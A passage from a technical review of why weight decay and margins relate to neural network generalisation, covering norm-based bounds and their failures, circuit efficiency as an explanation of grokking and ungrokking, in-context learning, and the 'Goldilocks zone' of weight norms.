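Their bound is directly related to the normalised margin. For a given weight norm, the product of the layer norms is largest when all layers have the same norm, where it equals (‖θ‖/√L)^L. Dividing this maximum by the output margin gives a constant divided by the normalised margin. At fixed depth, a network with twice the normalised margin therefore has a guarantee at least twice as strong.

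Golowich and colleagues also gave a bound that does not depend on depth, provided that the product of layer norms stays below a constant. This bound improves more slowly with data, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4. They call the condition "quite restrictive in practice", because if each of L layers has a Frobenius norm of 2, the bound already contains a factor of 2^L. They also proved that bounds for sets of networks defined by such layer norms must generally depend on the product in some way.

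### What a loose bound might still be good for

Defenders of these bounds can reply that a bound above 1 may still rank networks correctly. If the bound is 500 for one network and 50 for another, the second may generalise better, even though neither number is a possible error rate. Theorists also use the way a bound scales with n to show that networks can need fewer examples than kernel methods, which are linear models on fixed features.

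Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare networks, plotting the normalised margins of all training examples for each one. Margins were smaller on harder tasks. They were far larger on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, and random labels reduced them on both datasets. During training, the gap between test and training error closely followed the product of spectral norms, but did not follow the Euclidean norm of the weights.

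In the same experiments, Bartlett and colleagues trained with several strengths of weight decay and saw no visible improvement in the normalised margins, consistent with the small effect on test error that Zhang and colleagues had reported. The results therefore gave little support to the idea that weight decay helps by enlarging the normalised margin. The theory also did not explain why training without decay should find large margins, a question that later work on gradient descent addressed.

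### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the bounds improve with more data, as test error does. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Using the same margin criterion each time made networks trained on different amounts of data comparable.

As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. This growth outweighed the √n in the denominator, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related one grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times the data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7, while the bounds rose by a factor of almost 5. Ranking networks by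 these bounds is therefore wrong in a basic way, because it puts the network trained on more data last. Measuring the weights from zero, as weight decay does, did not remove the problem. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the reversal depends on how the network is trained.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which any bound based on uniform convergence must fail. Each input to a linear classifier has a few signal coordinates, which determine the class, and very many random noise coordinates. One pass of gradient descent from zero learns the correct signal weights but also adds the noise of every training example to the noise weights.

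In this set-up, the signal adds about 4 to the score of the correct class. On a training example, the learned noise weights add another 32 because they contain that example's noise. A new example's noise is nearly perpendicular to everything stored in the weights, so it adds roughly zero. The score stays near 4, and the classifier is almost always right.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong. Yet the altered dataset is as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires each classifier's error to be similar on nearly all datasets that could have occurred, including altered ones like this. The classifier has an error of almost 0 on new data and 1 on the altered set, so the smallest valid uniform bound is close to 1. Restricting the set to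 classifiers that gradient descent produces does not help, because the argument already uses only those.

A ReLU network behaved similarly in an experiment where it learned to separate points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although they were as typical of the data as the originals.

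The argument applies to two-sided bounds, such as the existing ones, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. It is strong evidence against uniform convergence as a general explanation of why networks trained without weight decay generalise, but Nagarajan and Kolter state that it does not rule out that explanation for networks trained with it.

### Ranking thousands of networks

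Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the largest direct test of the ranking claim in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings of an image network, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay, with three values for each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to the same low training loss, so nearly all exceeded 99% training accuracy and differed mainly in test accuracy. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks.

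For each proposed measure, they computed a rank correlation with the gap between test and training error. The correlation is 1 if the measure is always higher for the network with the larger gap, −1 if it is always lower, and 0 if there is no relation. A measure can score well just by tracking one influential setting, such as depth, so they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results.

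| Measure | All networks | One setting changed at a time | Only weight decay changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.124 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.669 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.073 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | −0.211 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.338 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.741 |

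The spectral bound ranked the networks in nearly the opposite of the right order, mainly because deeper networks had larger bounds but smaller gaps. When only depth changed, the correlation between bound and gap was −0.908. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a similar effect because it usually reduced the gap while increasing the norms.

Unlike the norms that failed, the path norm correlated positively with the generalisation gap for every setting. It multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products, so rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions leaves it unchanged. Sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights can damage the fit, did best overall.

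The last column is the most relevant to weight decay. Ranking the networks by strength of decay alone, in the conventional order, gave a correlation of 0.735 with the generalisation gap, while ranking them by weight norm gave 0.124. If decay improved generalisation simply by making the norm smaller, the norm should have predicted the gap much better. The evidence is correlational, with only three strengths of decay per comparison, but it suggests that a smaller raw weight norm does not explain the benefit.

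Averages can also make a measure look more dependable than it is. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. For each, it found at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) renewed the criticism, calling many generalisation measures "fragile" in its full title.

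### Setting the margin directly

Correlations cannot establish whether a larger normalised margin causes better generalisation. In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) therefore set the margin themselves. They scaled all inputs to the same length, used a squared loss that pulls the correct score towards a chosen target, and reset each layer's weights to a fixed Frobenius norm after each training step. When training reaches zero loss, the target determines the normalised margin exactly.

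With this control they reversed the pattern that Bartlett and colleagues had observed. They trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with true or random labels. Under ordinary conditions, the network with true labels had the larger spectrally normalised margins. When they fixed the layer norms and gave the random-label network a target 100 times as high, it had the larger margins, even though its test accuracy was 10%, against 81% for the network with true labels.

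Another experiment compared two identical networks trained to the same margins on the same 500 correctly labelled digits, one of which was also trained on 1,000 randomly labelled digits. Their normalised margins on the 500 digits were very similar, but test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on correct labels and 35% for the other.

This pair is consistent with the theorem and shows why the bound has to be loose. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every network at once, including the one that also memorised random labels. Any valid bound that uses only the normalised margins on those 500 digits must therefore allow an error of at least 65%, even for the network whose actual error was 19%. A tighter bound would have to use some further property of the network or its training.

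In ordinary training, however, the normalised margin strongly affected test accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 digits and changed the margin by varying the size of the initial weights, by varying the target score, and by using the full procedure with fixed norms. They plotted test accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layer norms. The three methods gave nearly the same curve, and accuracy rose with this normalised margin.

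Their explanation concerns typical networks rather than the worst one. Among very wide random networks that fit the training data with margin γ, the average prediction on a new input grows with γ, while the random spread around it grows with the scale of the weights. The normalised margin is the ratio of γ to that scale, so a network with a small normalised margin makes noisy predictions. If this is right, averaging many such networks should cancel the noise. It did on the task of telling odd digits from even ones, where averages of networks with small normalised margins matched the accuracy of single networks with large ones.

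The defenders' reply is therefore only partly right. Normalised margins were larger on easy tasks than on hard ones, and they correctly ranked how well similar networks generalised when little besides the margin changed. The spectral bound failed to track generalisation when depth varied and, with small batches, when dataset size varied. A larger normalised margin can improve test accuracy in a fixed set-up, but these experiments give no reason to think that weight decay usually works by increasing the margin.

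### Following the error through training

A recent alternative is to analyse the path a network takes during training instead of a whole set of networks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, September 2026) does this for networks with skip connections, trained by gradient descent on squared error with weight decay.

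They divide the input space into cells, each containing one training example, and split the error on new data into three parts. The data error depends on how well a training label represents the true function across its cell, and training cannot change it. The optimisation error is the error on the training examples, weighted by how much of the data falls in each cell. The prediction variation error measures how much the network's output varies within a cell, and a network that fits every training example can still have this error.

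In a homogeneous network, weight decay reduces the prediction variation by shrinking all outputs, while the loss keeps the outputs at the training examples in place. Wang and colleagues prove that their upper limit on the variation is multiplied by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, apart from some remainder terms. With the earlier values η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the shrinking part falls to 37% of its initial value in about 10,000 steps. They explain grokking as the case where the network fits its training data long before then, so that generalisation arrives late. Their account agrees with the slow drift that Boursier and colleagues found, but allows finite steps and covers the layers separately.

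The remainder terms limit the theorem's guarantee. One depends on how far the network is from being homogeneous, and another is proportional to the penalised loss at the start of the period. A third is proportional to the size of the loss gradient divided by λ. When training settles, the loss gradient and weight decay cancel, so the gradient has size λ‖θ‖ and the third remainder becomes a constant times the weight norm. The constants are unspecified, and the guarantee may be too weak to be useful unless the final norm is small.

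The account of grokking also needs a doubtful assumption. To prove that training reaches zero loss, Wang and colleagues assume that the zero-loss solutions separate the starting weights from the region near the origin, so that the weights must come close to a solution as they shrink. But zero loss imposes one equation for each target value, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With two or more target values, the set is generally too thin to separate the two regions, just as a thread cannot divide a room. The proof that the variation shrinks does not depend on this assumption. The paper contains no experiments, and Wang and colleagues describe its links to grokking and to differences between layers as qualitative, not as predictions for a particular network.

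## Why weight decay favours generalising circuits over memorising ones

The random-label experiments left open the possibility that weight decay favours learning the rule behind the labels because memorising them takes larger weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions. The theory compares the circuits inside a network, whereas the generalisation bounds treat the network as a single function.

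### Score per unit of norm

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, stays above zero even when a network classifies every training example correctly. With two classes, an example on which the correct score leads by 2 has a loss of log(1 + e⁻²), about 0.127, and a lead of 4 reduces this to 0.018. The loss gradient therefore keeps pushing the lead up, which takes larger weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Training settles where the two effects balance.

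Suppose the network contains two circuits that both fit the training data. One computes the general rule, and the other stores the training examples individually. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. An efficient circuit reduces the loss more for the same penalty, so it should be the stronger of the two at the balance point.

Weight decay favours more efficient circuits, which explains grokking if the generalising circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. The memorising circuit appears first and brings training accuracy to 100%. As the generalising circuit grows, shifting weight norm to it from the memorising circuit can reduce the penalised loss further. Test accuracy jumps once the generalising circuit's correct scores outweigh the memorising circuit's wrong scores on new inputs.

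### How the penalty divides a score between two circuits

Varma and colleagues worked this out in a toy model where the circuits are fixed and training only adjusts their strengths. Let P be a circuit's norm at strength 1. In a homogeneous network of κ layers, multiplying the scores by w takes weights that are only w^(1/κ) times as large, so a circuit of strength w has norm

P · w^(1/κ).

Weight decay penalises the squared norm, P² · w^(2/κ). Suppose the generalising circuit has P = 1, the memorising circuit has P = 2, and together they must produce a score of 10. The table gives the sum of their squared norms for several ways of dividing the score between them.

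| Score from generalising circuit | Score from memorising circuit | Penalty with κ = 1 | Penalty with κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 12.6 |

With κ = 1, the penalty is lowest when the generalising circuit produces 8 units of the score and the memorising circuit produces 2. The penalty grows with the square of the strength, so each unit of score a circuit produces adds more than the one before. If the generalising circuit produces the whole score, its tenth unit adds 10² − 9² = 19 to the penalty, while the memorising circuit's first unit would add only 4. Shifting some of the score to the less efficient memorising circuit therefore lowers the penalty, until the split reaches 8 to 2.

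With κ = 4, the penalty grows with the square root of the strength, so each unit of strength adds less than the one before. The generalising circuit's tenth unit now adds only √10 − √9 = 0.16, while the memorising circuit's first unit still adds 4. Any split between the circuits uses more norm than necessary, so all the strength goes to the generalising circuit.

The change comes at κ = 2, where the penalty is proportional to the strength. This is the two-layer case from earlier, in which the less productive of two hidden units shrank to zero. Varma and colleagues proved that for κ of 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit keeps any strength at the optimum. Below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). This formula does not include the weight decay coefficient, so stronger decay lowers the total score without changing how it is divided between the circuits.

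They also simulated training in this model, giving the generalising circuit a norm of 1 and the memorising circuit a norm of 2. With κ = 1.2, the formula then makes the generalising circuit eight times as strong. To slow the generalising circuit's growth, they wrote each circuit's strength as a product of two numbers. One started at zero for both circuits, and the other started at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one. The result looked like grokking, with the generalising circuit growing noticeably only from about step 2,500. When they raised the generalising circuit's norm to 4, the test loss never fell. When both circuits could grow equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but they set the efficiencies by hand, so it cannot show that real generalising circuits are more efficient than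 memorising ones.

### The critical dataset size

Suppose we add one example to the training set. A circuit that computes the general rule already gets the example right and needs no change. A memorising circuit usually gets it wrong, and correcting the error takes extra weight norm. Memorisation should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the efficiency of the general rule stays the same.

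For very small datasets, memorising should require a smaller weight norm than learning the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs a squared norm of 2 per example and that the rule needs 3,000 in total to produce scores of the same size. Memorising then needs less norm below 1,500 examples, and the rule needs less above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. If a task has few possible inputs, even the complete dataset may be smaller than this.

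Two surprising predictions follow. A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, an effect called ungrokking. The critical size should also be the same for any nonzero strength of weight decay, because the division between circuits does not depend on that strength.

### The circuit for modular addition

Testing these predictions requires a task on which researchers can recognise the generalising circuit. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already found such a circuit in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. They then worked out from the weights how the network computes its answers.

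The network adds by rotation. For a chosen frequency k, it represents the number a by the angle 2πka/113. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for a + b, and any full turns drop out, just as multiples of 113 do in modular addition. Each candidate answer c then receives a score close to a weighted sum, over a few frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

All the cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency separates the answers badly. With 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps are almost a full turn of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores 1.4. (A later section covers a proof that margin maximisation leads to features of this kind.)

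Two tests confirmed that the network relies on this method. Removing the five frequencies from the network's outputs reduced its performance to chance, and removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to follow the circuit through training. The network memorised its training data in the first 1,400 epochs, where an epoch is one pass over the training set. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the test loss stayed high, but the network relied more and more on these frequencies for its training answers, and its weight norm fell. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the norm dropped sharply, the remaining memorisation disappeared, and the test loss suddenly fell. The generalising circuit had formed well before the jump in test accuracy. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) similarly attributes the delay to noise from the memorising algorithm, which hampers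 the general one until late in training.

Without any regularisation, their networks never grokked, and the generalising circuit did not seem to form. Dropout could replace weight decay, which suggests that pressure on the norm is only one way to favour the rule. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights did not work at any of the three strengths they tried. They guess that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few hidden units, while the rotation method has to spread it over many. The efficiency of a circuit therefore depends on which norm the penalty uses.

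### Measuring the cost of each circuit

Varma and colleagues used the same task to compare the two kinds of circuit. They trained networks on random labels to get pure memorisation, and on large datasets to get pure generalisation, keeping only those large-dataset networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the rotation method. They varied the dataset size, the strength of decay and the random seed (which fixes the starting weights) to find how much norm each kind of network needed for a given score.

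The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in memorising networks but stayed flat in generalising ones. This is the most direct support for the theory, and it fills the gap that the random-label experiments left. However, random labels may exaggerate the effect, because a network memorising real sums can exploit some of their structure. For instance, it could reuse its stored answer to 3 + 5 for 5 + 3.

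Efficiency varied so much between seeds that some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that many circuits implement the same algorithm with different efficiency, and that the starting weights determine which one training finds. In the rotation method, for example, one set of frequencies may separate the answers better than another for the same norm.

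### Losing the rule again

To test for ungrokking, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, so that every network learned the rule, and then continued training them on small subsets of different sizes. Test accuracy stayed high for the larger subsets and fell almost to zero for the smaller ones, with a sharp transition between them. Training accuracy remained perfect throughout.

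This result is hard to explain without a pressure like the one the theory describes. The network already fitted every example in the subset, so it did not need to memorise any of them to be accurate. The result also rules out the simple view that a network drifts among solutions during training until it finds the rule, and then stays there. Networks often forget when they train on new material, but here the only change was the removal of old examples.

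The final accuracy also hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as predicted. This was a risky prediction, since one might expect stronger decay to help the network keep the rule on smaller datasets. Ungrokking also occurred on nine further tasks, including modular arithmetic and permutations, and for most of them the transition point again did not depend on decay strength.

One earlier observation seems to conflict with this. For addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues found that networks never generalised with λ = 1 but did with λ = 5. They supposed that a table of only 2,809 sums is so easy to memorise that networks need stronger decay to favour the rule. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, stronger decay can speed up the transition but cannot change which circuit it favours, so the networks with λ = 1 may have needed more time.

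### Networks that generalise halfway

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Training might then produce either one or a mixture, depending on κ. A mixture would give a late rise to middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end, and one reached 83% test accuracy.

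Many other runs only passed through this state. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule, and that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more time. The six runs are therefore weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is, and the theory did not strictly predict them.

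Under the toy model, a mixture of generalising and memorising circuits is surprising in a one-layer transformer. The signal passes through at least four weight matrices in turn, which suggests a κ well above 2, where only the most efficient circuit should survive. But the toy model adds up the squared norms of separate circuits, whereas circuits in a real network can share weights. A network may also contain several partly general circuits, so middling accuracy does not have to mean an even mix of one generalising circuit and one memorising circuit.

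The critical size also depended on the starting weights. Networks that began with the rule and then lost part of it reached about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. If the critical size depended only on the most efficient circuits available, these dataset sizes should match. For small datasets, training from the rule also ended with a lower loss than training from random weights, so the networks that started from random weights had missed better solutions. Varma and colleagues accept that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

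### Too little data or too little time

Below the critical dataset size, a network should never generalise, but a run that fails to generalise may just have been too short. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in 40,000 epochs when training on 20% of the sums, about 2,550 examples, yet the network with 1,532 examples did generalise after 18 million epochs. The time to grok rises extremely fast as the dataset shrinks, and Varma and colleagues say their theory does not explain this.

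Later work has the same difficulty. In one setting of *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), again with modulus 113 and apparently a quarter of the sums (roughly 3,200) for training, all 16 networks memorised and none generalised within the training budget. This training set is far larger than the critical size that Varma's experiments suggest, so slow training is a more likely explanation than the rule being inefficient.

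*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a data threshold for grokking in a transformer of about 12,000 parameters. The threshold depended more on the modulus, which sets the number of possible answers, than on how the task combined its inputs. The modulus also seems to matter in Nanda and colleagues' runs, where about 3,800 examples were enough for modulus 113 but about 16,000 were too few for modulus 401. A rule with more possible answers may need a larger weight norm, which would raise the critical dataset size, though differences in learning speed could have the same effect.

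In the study of the 12,000-parameter model, single runs suggested three clear findings, including that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking, but repeating the runs with other random seeds refuted all three. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) treats the critical dataset size and ungrokking as established results, but because results can vary so much between seeds, independent repetitions are better evidence than citations.

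### Why the rule comes late

The theory assumes that the generalising circuit develops slowly but does not explain why. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) propose a reason for transformers in *Grokking as Structural Inference*. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different input positions, has to give enough weight to every position that matters. If it gives almost no weight to one of the two numbers in a sum, the later layers need very large weights to recover the answer.

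Once the later layers have memorised the training set, the loss is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would correct the attention. Hidajat and colleagues prove that this gradient has an upper limit proportional to the square root of the loss, so a hundredfold drop in loss lowers the limit tenfold. Weight decay then has to weaken the memorising layers before the attention can improve. In this account, weight decay removes an obstacle to learning the rule, in addition to any tendency to favour efficient circuits.

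The proof covers a transformer with a single attention head, and it limits the size of the gradient, not the size of the training step. AdamW rescales its steps, so a small gradient need not mean slow learning. In the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, the rotation circuit formed when the training loss was already low.

Grokking can also occur in models that have no hidden circuits. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) produced it in a linear model with four input features and only two training points. They started the model with large weights on three irrelevant features and a tiny weight on the relevant one. The model soon fitted the training points but predicted new points well only much later. Without weight decay, it did not grok. A delayed rise in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence for competing circuits unless researchers have also measured the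 circuits themselves, as they have for modular addition.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues consider their explanation's dependence on weight decay its biggest limitation. Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, and Miller and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues in which a form of grokking occurred without any explicit penalty. Kumar and colleagues attributed it to a change from nearly fixed features to learned ones.

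Varma and colleagues reply that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, and that this adds to the effect of weight decay. The reply is plausible because efficiency, like the normalised margin, measures the scores relative to the norm that produces them, and Lyu and Li's result on that margin holds without weight decay. It would also explain why weaker decay usually slows grokking but does not always prevent it. But the reply was speculation added to fit known results, and it needs further work to cover the cases, discussed in the next section, where networks grok while their weight norm rises.

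### In-context learning

Some evidence also comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to use examples in its input to solve a new task without any change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. The ninth character always appeared among the eight, so the network could copy the label from there. It could also memorise the labels, because each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training. To tell the two strategies apart, they tested the network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works.

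Without a penalty on the weights, copying appeared early and then slowly faded as memorisation took over, even though the training loss kept falling. With a moderate squared-norm penalty, copying lasted until the end of training and memorisation faded instead. With too strong a penalty, copying also faded, and memorisation did not develop.

Singh and colleagues inferred that copying needs less weight norm than memorisation. Varma and colleagues offered circuit efficiency as the explanation, since a copying circuit works for any number of characters while memorisation has to store each one. Applying weight decay to only some layers gave results consistent with this. Copying still faded when only the attention layers had decay, but it lasted better when the decay applied to the layers that probably store the memorised labels or to those that encode the images.

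The runs without weight decay are a problem for the reply about implicit bias. If copying is the more efficient strategy and gradient descent always favours efficient circuits, copying should have survived in those runs, but it did not. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorisation can eventually reach a slightly lower loss because attention never matches two images perfectly. Efficiency is then only one influence on which circuit lasts, and without weight decay it can be too weak to decide the outcome.

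Weight decay can also favour memorisation over generalisation. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyses a minimal model in which in-context learning persists without weight decay but can fade when weight decay is applied to the attention weights. The outcome depends on which weights decay shrinks and on how well the network can memorise. Weight decay is also not the only way to preserve in-context learning. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), it lasted when the image to label exactly matched one in the context.

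Singh and colleagues used synthetic data and two seeds per setting, and did not test large language models. They note that the developers of the language model Chinchilla saw the benefit of weight decay only late in training, when in-context learning might otherwise fade, but the suggested link has not been tested directly. Varma and colleagues consider it important that predicting text, unlike modular addition, draws on many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, none of which fits the training data alone. Efficiency is harder to define for such partial circuits. They probably also vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, so any effect of decay on them would be gradual, without the sudden jump that made the theory testable in small networks.

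## The proposed Goldilocks zone for weight norm

A rival to the circuit-efficiency explanation is that generalising networks lie in a particular range of weight norms, neither too small nor too large, called the Goldilocks zone. If circuit efficiency were the full explanation, a lower norm would help for as long as the network could still fit its data. Researchers have also used the name "Goldilocks zone" for a shell of good starting points and for a range of training settings. The differences matter because *Omnigrok*, the main paper on the norm of solutions, credits the idea to a study of starting points.

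### A shell of starting points

In *The Goldilocks zone*, Fort and Scherlis (2019) studied networks before training. Standard methods draw each starting weight at random from a bell curve, so when there are many weights, their norm is almost the same in every draw. For example, a million weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 have a norm very close to 10. Starting points therefore lie near the surface of a sphere whose radius depends on the chosen standard deviation. Fort and Scherlis varied this radius and measured the curvature of the loss around random points.

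The curvature in a direction is positive if the loss bends upwards and negative if it bends downwards. Fort and Scherlis's main measure is the sum of the curvatures along the principal directions, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If 100 directions all have curvature 1, the ratio is 100/10 = 10. If half of them have curvature −1 instead, the ratio is 0. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the ratio was high only within a range of radii, which they named the Goldilocks zone. At the standard starting radius the ratio was about 6, so nearly every random direction curved upwards.

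They attribute this curvature mostly to the scale of the weights. Near the origin, an untrained network gives all ten classes almost the same score, and the loss stays close to log 10, about 2.3. Further out, the network makes confident wrong predictions, and the loss grows as a power of the radius. If a point lies 3 units from the origin, a step of 4 units at right angles to the radius ends 5 units from the origin, whichever way it goes. The loss therefore tends to rise on both sides, and the point looks like the bottom of a valley. They could not fully explain why the curvature becomes very uneven at the outer edge of the zone.

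These measurements concern how easily a network trains. The curvature ratio did not correlate with accuracy, and Fort and Scherlis concluded that it indicates a good place to start training rather than a good place to end. In an experiment that bore more directly on solutions, they trained networks that could move only within random low-dimensional surfaces at a fixed radius. Validation accuracy was good only near the standard radius, but this is weak evidence about generalisation because a network with so few free directions may fail to fit its data. They only hypothesised that the zone also contains unusually many good final points.

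*Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) showed that a network with any weight norm can lie in the zone if its softmax has a suitable temperature, so the zone is not really a range of norms. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the temperature is a number that divides all the scores first. In a homogeneous network of L layers, a temperature of α to the power L exactly cancels the effect of multiplying every weight by α. The curvature ratio is then unchanged, and if the learning rate is multiplied by α², gradient descent follows the same path at the new scale.

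The Goldilocks zone depends on how confident the predictions are. Vysogorets and colleagues split the curvature into a part that is never negative and a part whose positive and negative values roughly balance. The zone is where the non-negative part is larger. At very large norms, the predictions become completely confident and the non-negative part vanishes, while at very small norms it shrinks faster than the balanced part.

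They also found that the zone is a poor predictor of whether a network can be trained. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the zone extended from the usual starting scale to 18 times that scale. Yet above 1.8 times the usual scale, the network never did better than chance on CIFAR-10 at any learning rate they tried. Some fully connected networks trained well from starting points far below the zone, because their weights grew until they entered it.

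### A range of training settings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) used the term "Goldilocks zone" for something else in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. Their small model learns a vector for each number. To add two numbers, it adds their vectors and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. They varied the decoder's weight decay and the learning rates of the vectors and the decoder.

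In each training run, the model generalised promptly, generalised after a delay, memorised the training data without generalising, or failed to fit it. The Goldilocks zone here is the region of learning rates and decay strengths that led to prompt or delayed generalisation. It lies between the settings that led to memorisation and those that led to failure. Because the zone is defined by these settings, it does not directly specify the norm of the trained network.

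The paper also explains how the learned vectors affect generalisation. Suppose the decoder has learned 6 + 8 = 14 from a training example. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and answers correctly without having seen that example. Vectors that are evenly spaced along a line have these matching sums, so the model generalises. *Omnigrok* later used this idea to explain why grokking is so dramatic in arithmetic.

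### A shell of solutions

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues proposed that generalising solutions concentrate around a sphere of some radius w_c. As evidence, they trained networks at each of many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights to the chosen norm after every step, and recorded the final training and test losses. This gave a curve of each loss against weight norm.

Below w_c, the weights are too small to fit the data, and both losses are high. Above it, the training loss stays near zero while the test loss rises again. The training curve therefore resembles an L and the test curve a U. A network that starts with a large norm quickly fits its data but predicts poorly. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights, as in the two-phase theory of Boursier and colleagues. *Omnigrok* adds that the network generalises once the norm comes close to w_c.

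Networks that generalise well also exist at the larger norms on the right arm of the U. Liu and colleagues point out that the best possible training loss cannot rise with the norm, because one can add useless weights to a network without changing its outputs. Adding such weights to a network that generalises well likewise raises its norm and leaves its test loss unchanged. The test loss rises on the right arm because training from a random start tends to stop at worse solutions, so the curve depends on how the network was trained and for how long. Liu and colleagues call the U shape "empirically common rather than provably universal".

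### How long the shrinking should take

Suppose the loss gradient is negligible once the network fits its data, so that only decay changes the norm w. *Omnigrok* writes γ for the decay coefficient λ. The norm then follows

dw/dt = −γw, so w(t) = w₀e^(−γt),

and it falls from w₀ to w_c in time

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Each training step advances time by the learning rate η, so weight decay γ takes ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) steps to shrink the norm from w₀ to w_c. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, halving the norm takes 0.693/0.001 = 693 steps. With a decay of 0.1, it takes 6,930. The starting norm matters less because the number of steps grows with its logarithm, so a hundredfold reduction takes 6.6 times as many steps as halving.

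Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a student network that learned to imitate a teacher network of the same design from 100 examples. The student's test loss was lowest when its weight norm was about the same as the teacher's. They then started the student with weights at twice the usual scale. It never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03, and generalised much sooner with a decay of 1. The time to fit the training data did not depend on the decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as predicted. When the student started at half the usual scale, it generalised quickly whatever the decay.

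The inverse relation also held for a transformer trained on modular addition, over a roughly hundredfold range of decay strengths. For networks trained on handwritten digits, it held for decays between about 0.1 and 1. At weaker decays, the digit networks generalised sooner than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that implicit bias also contributes.

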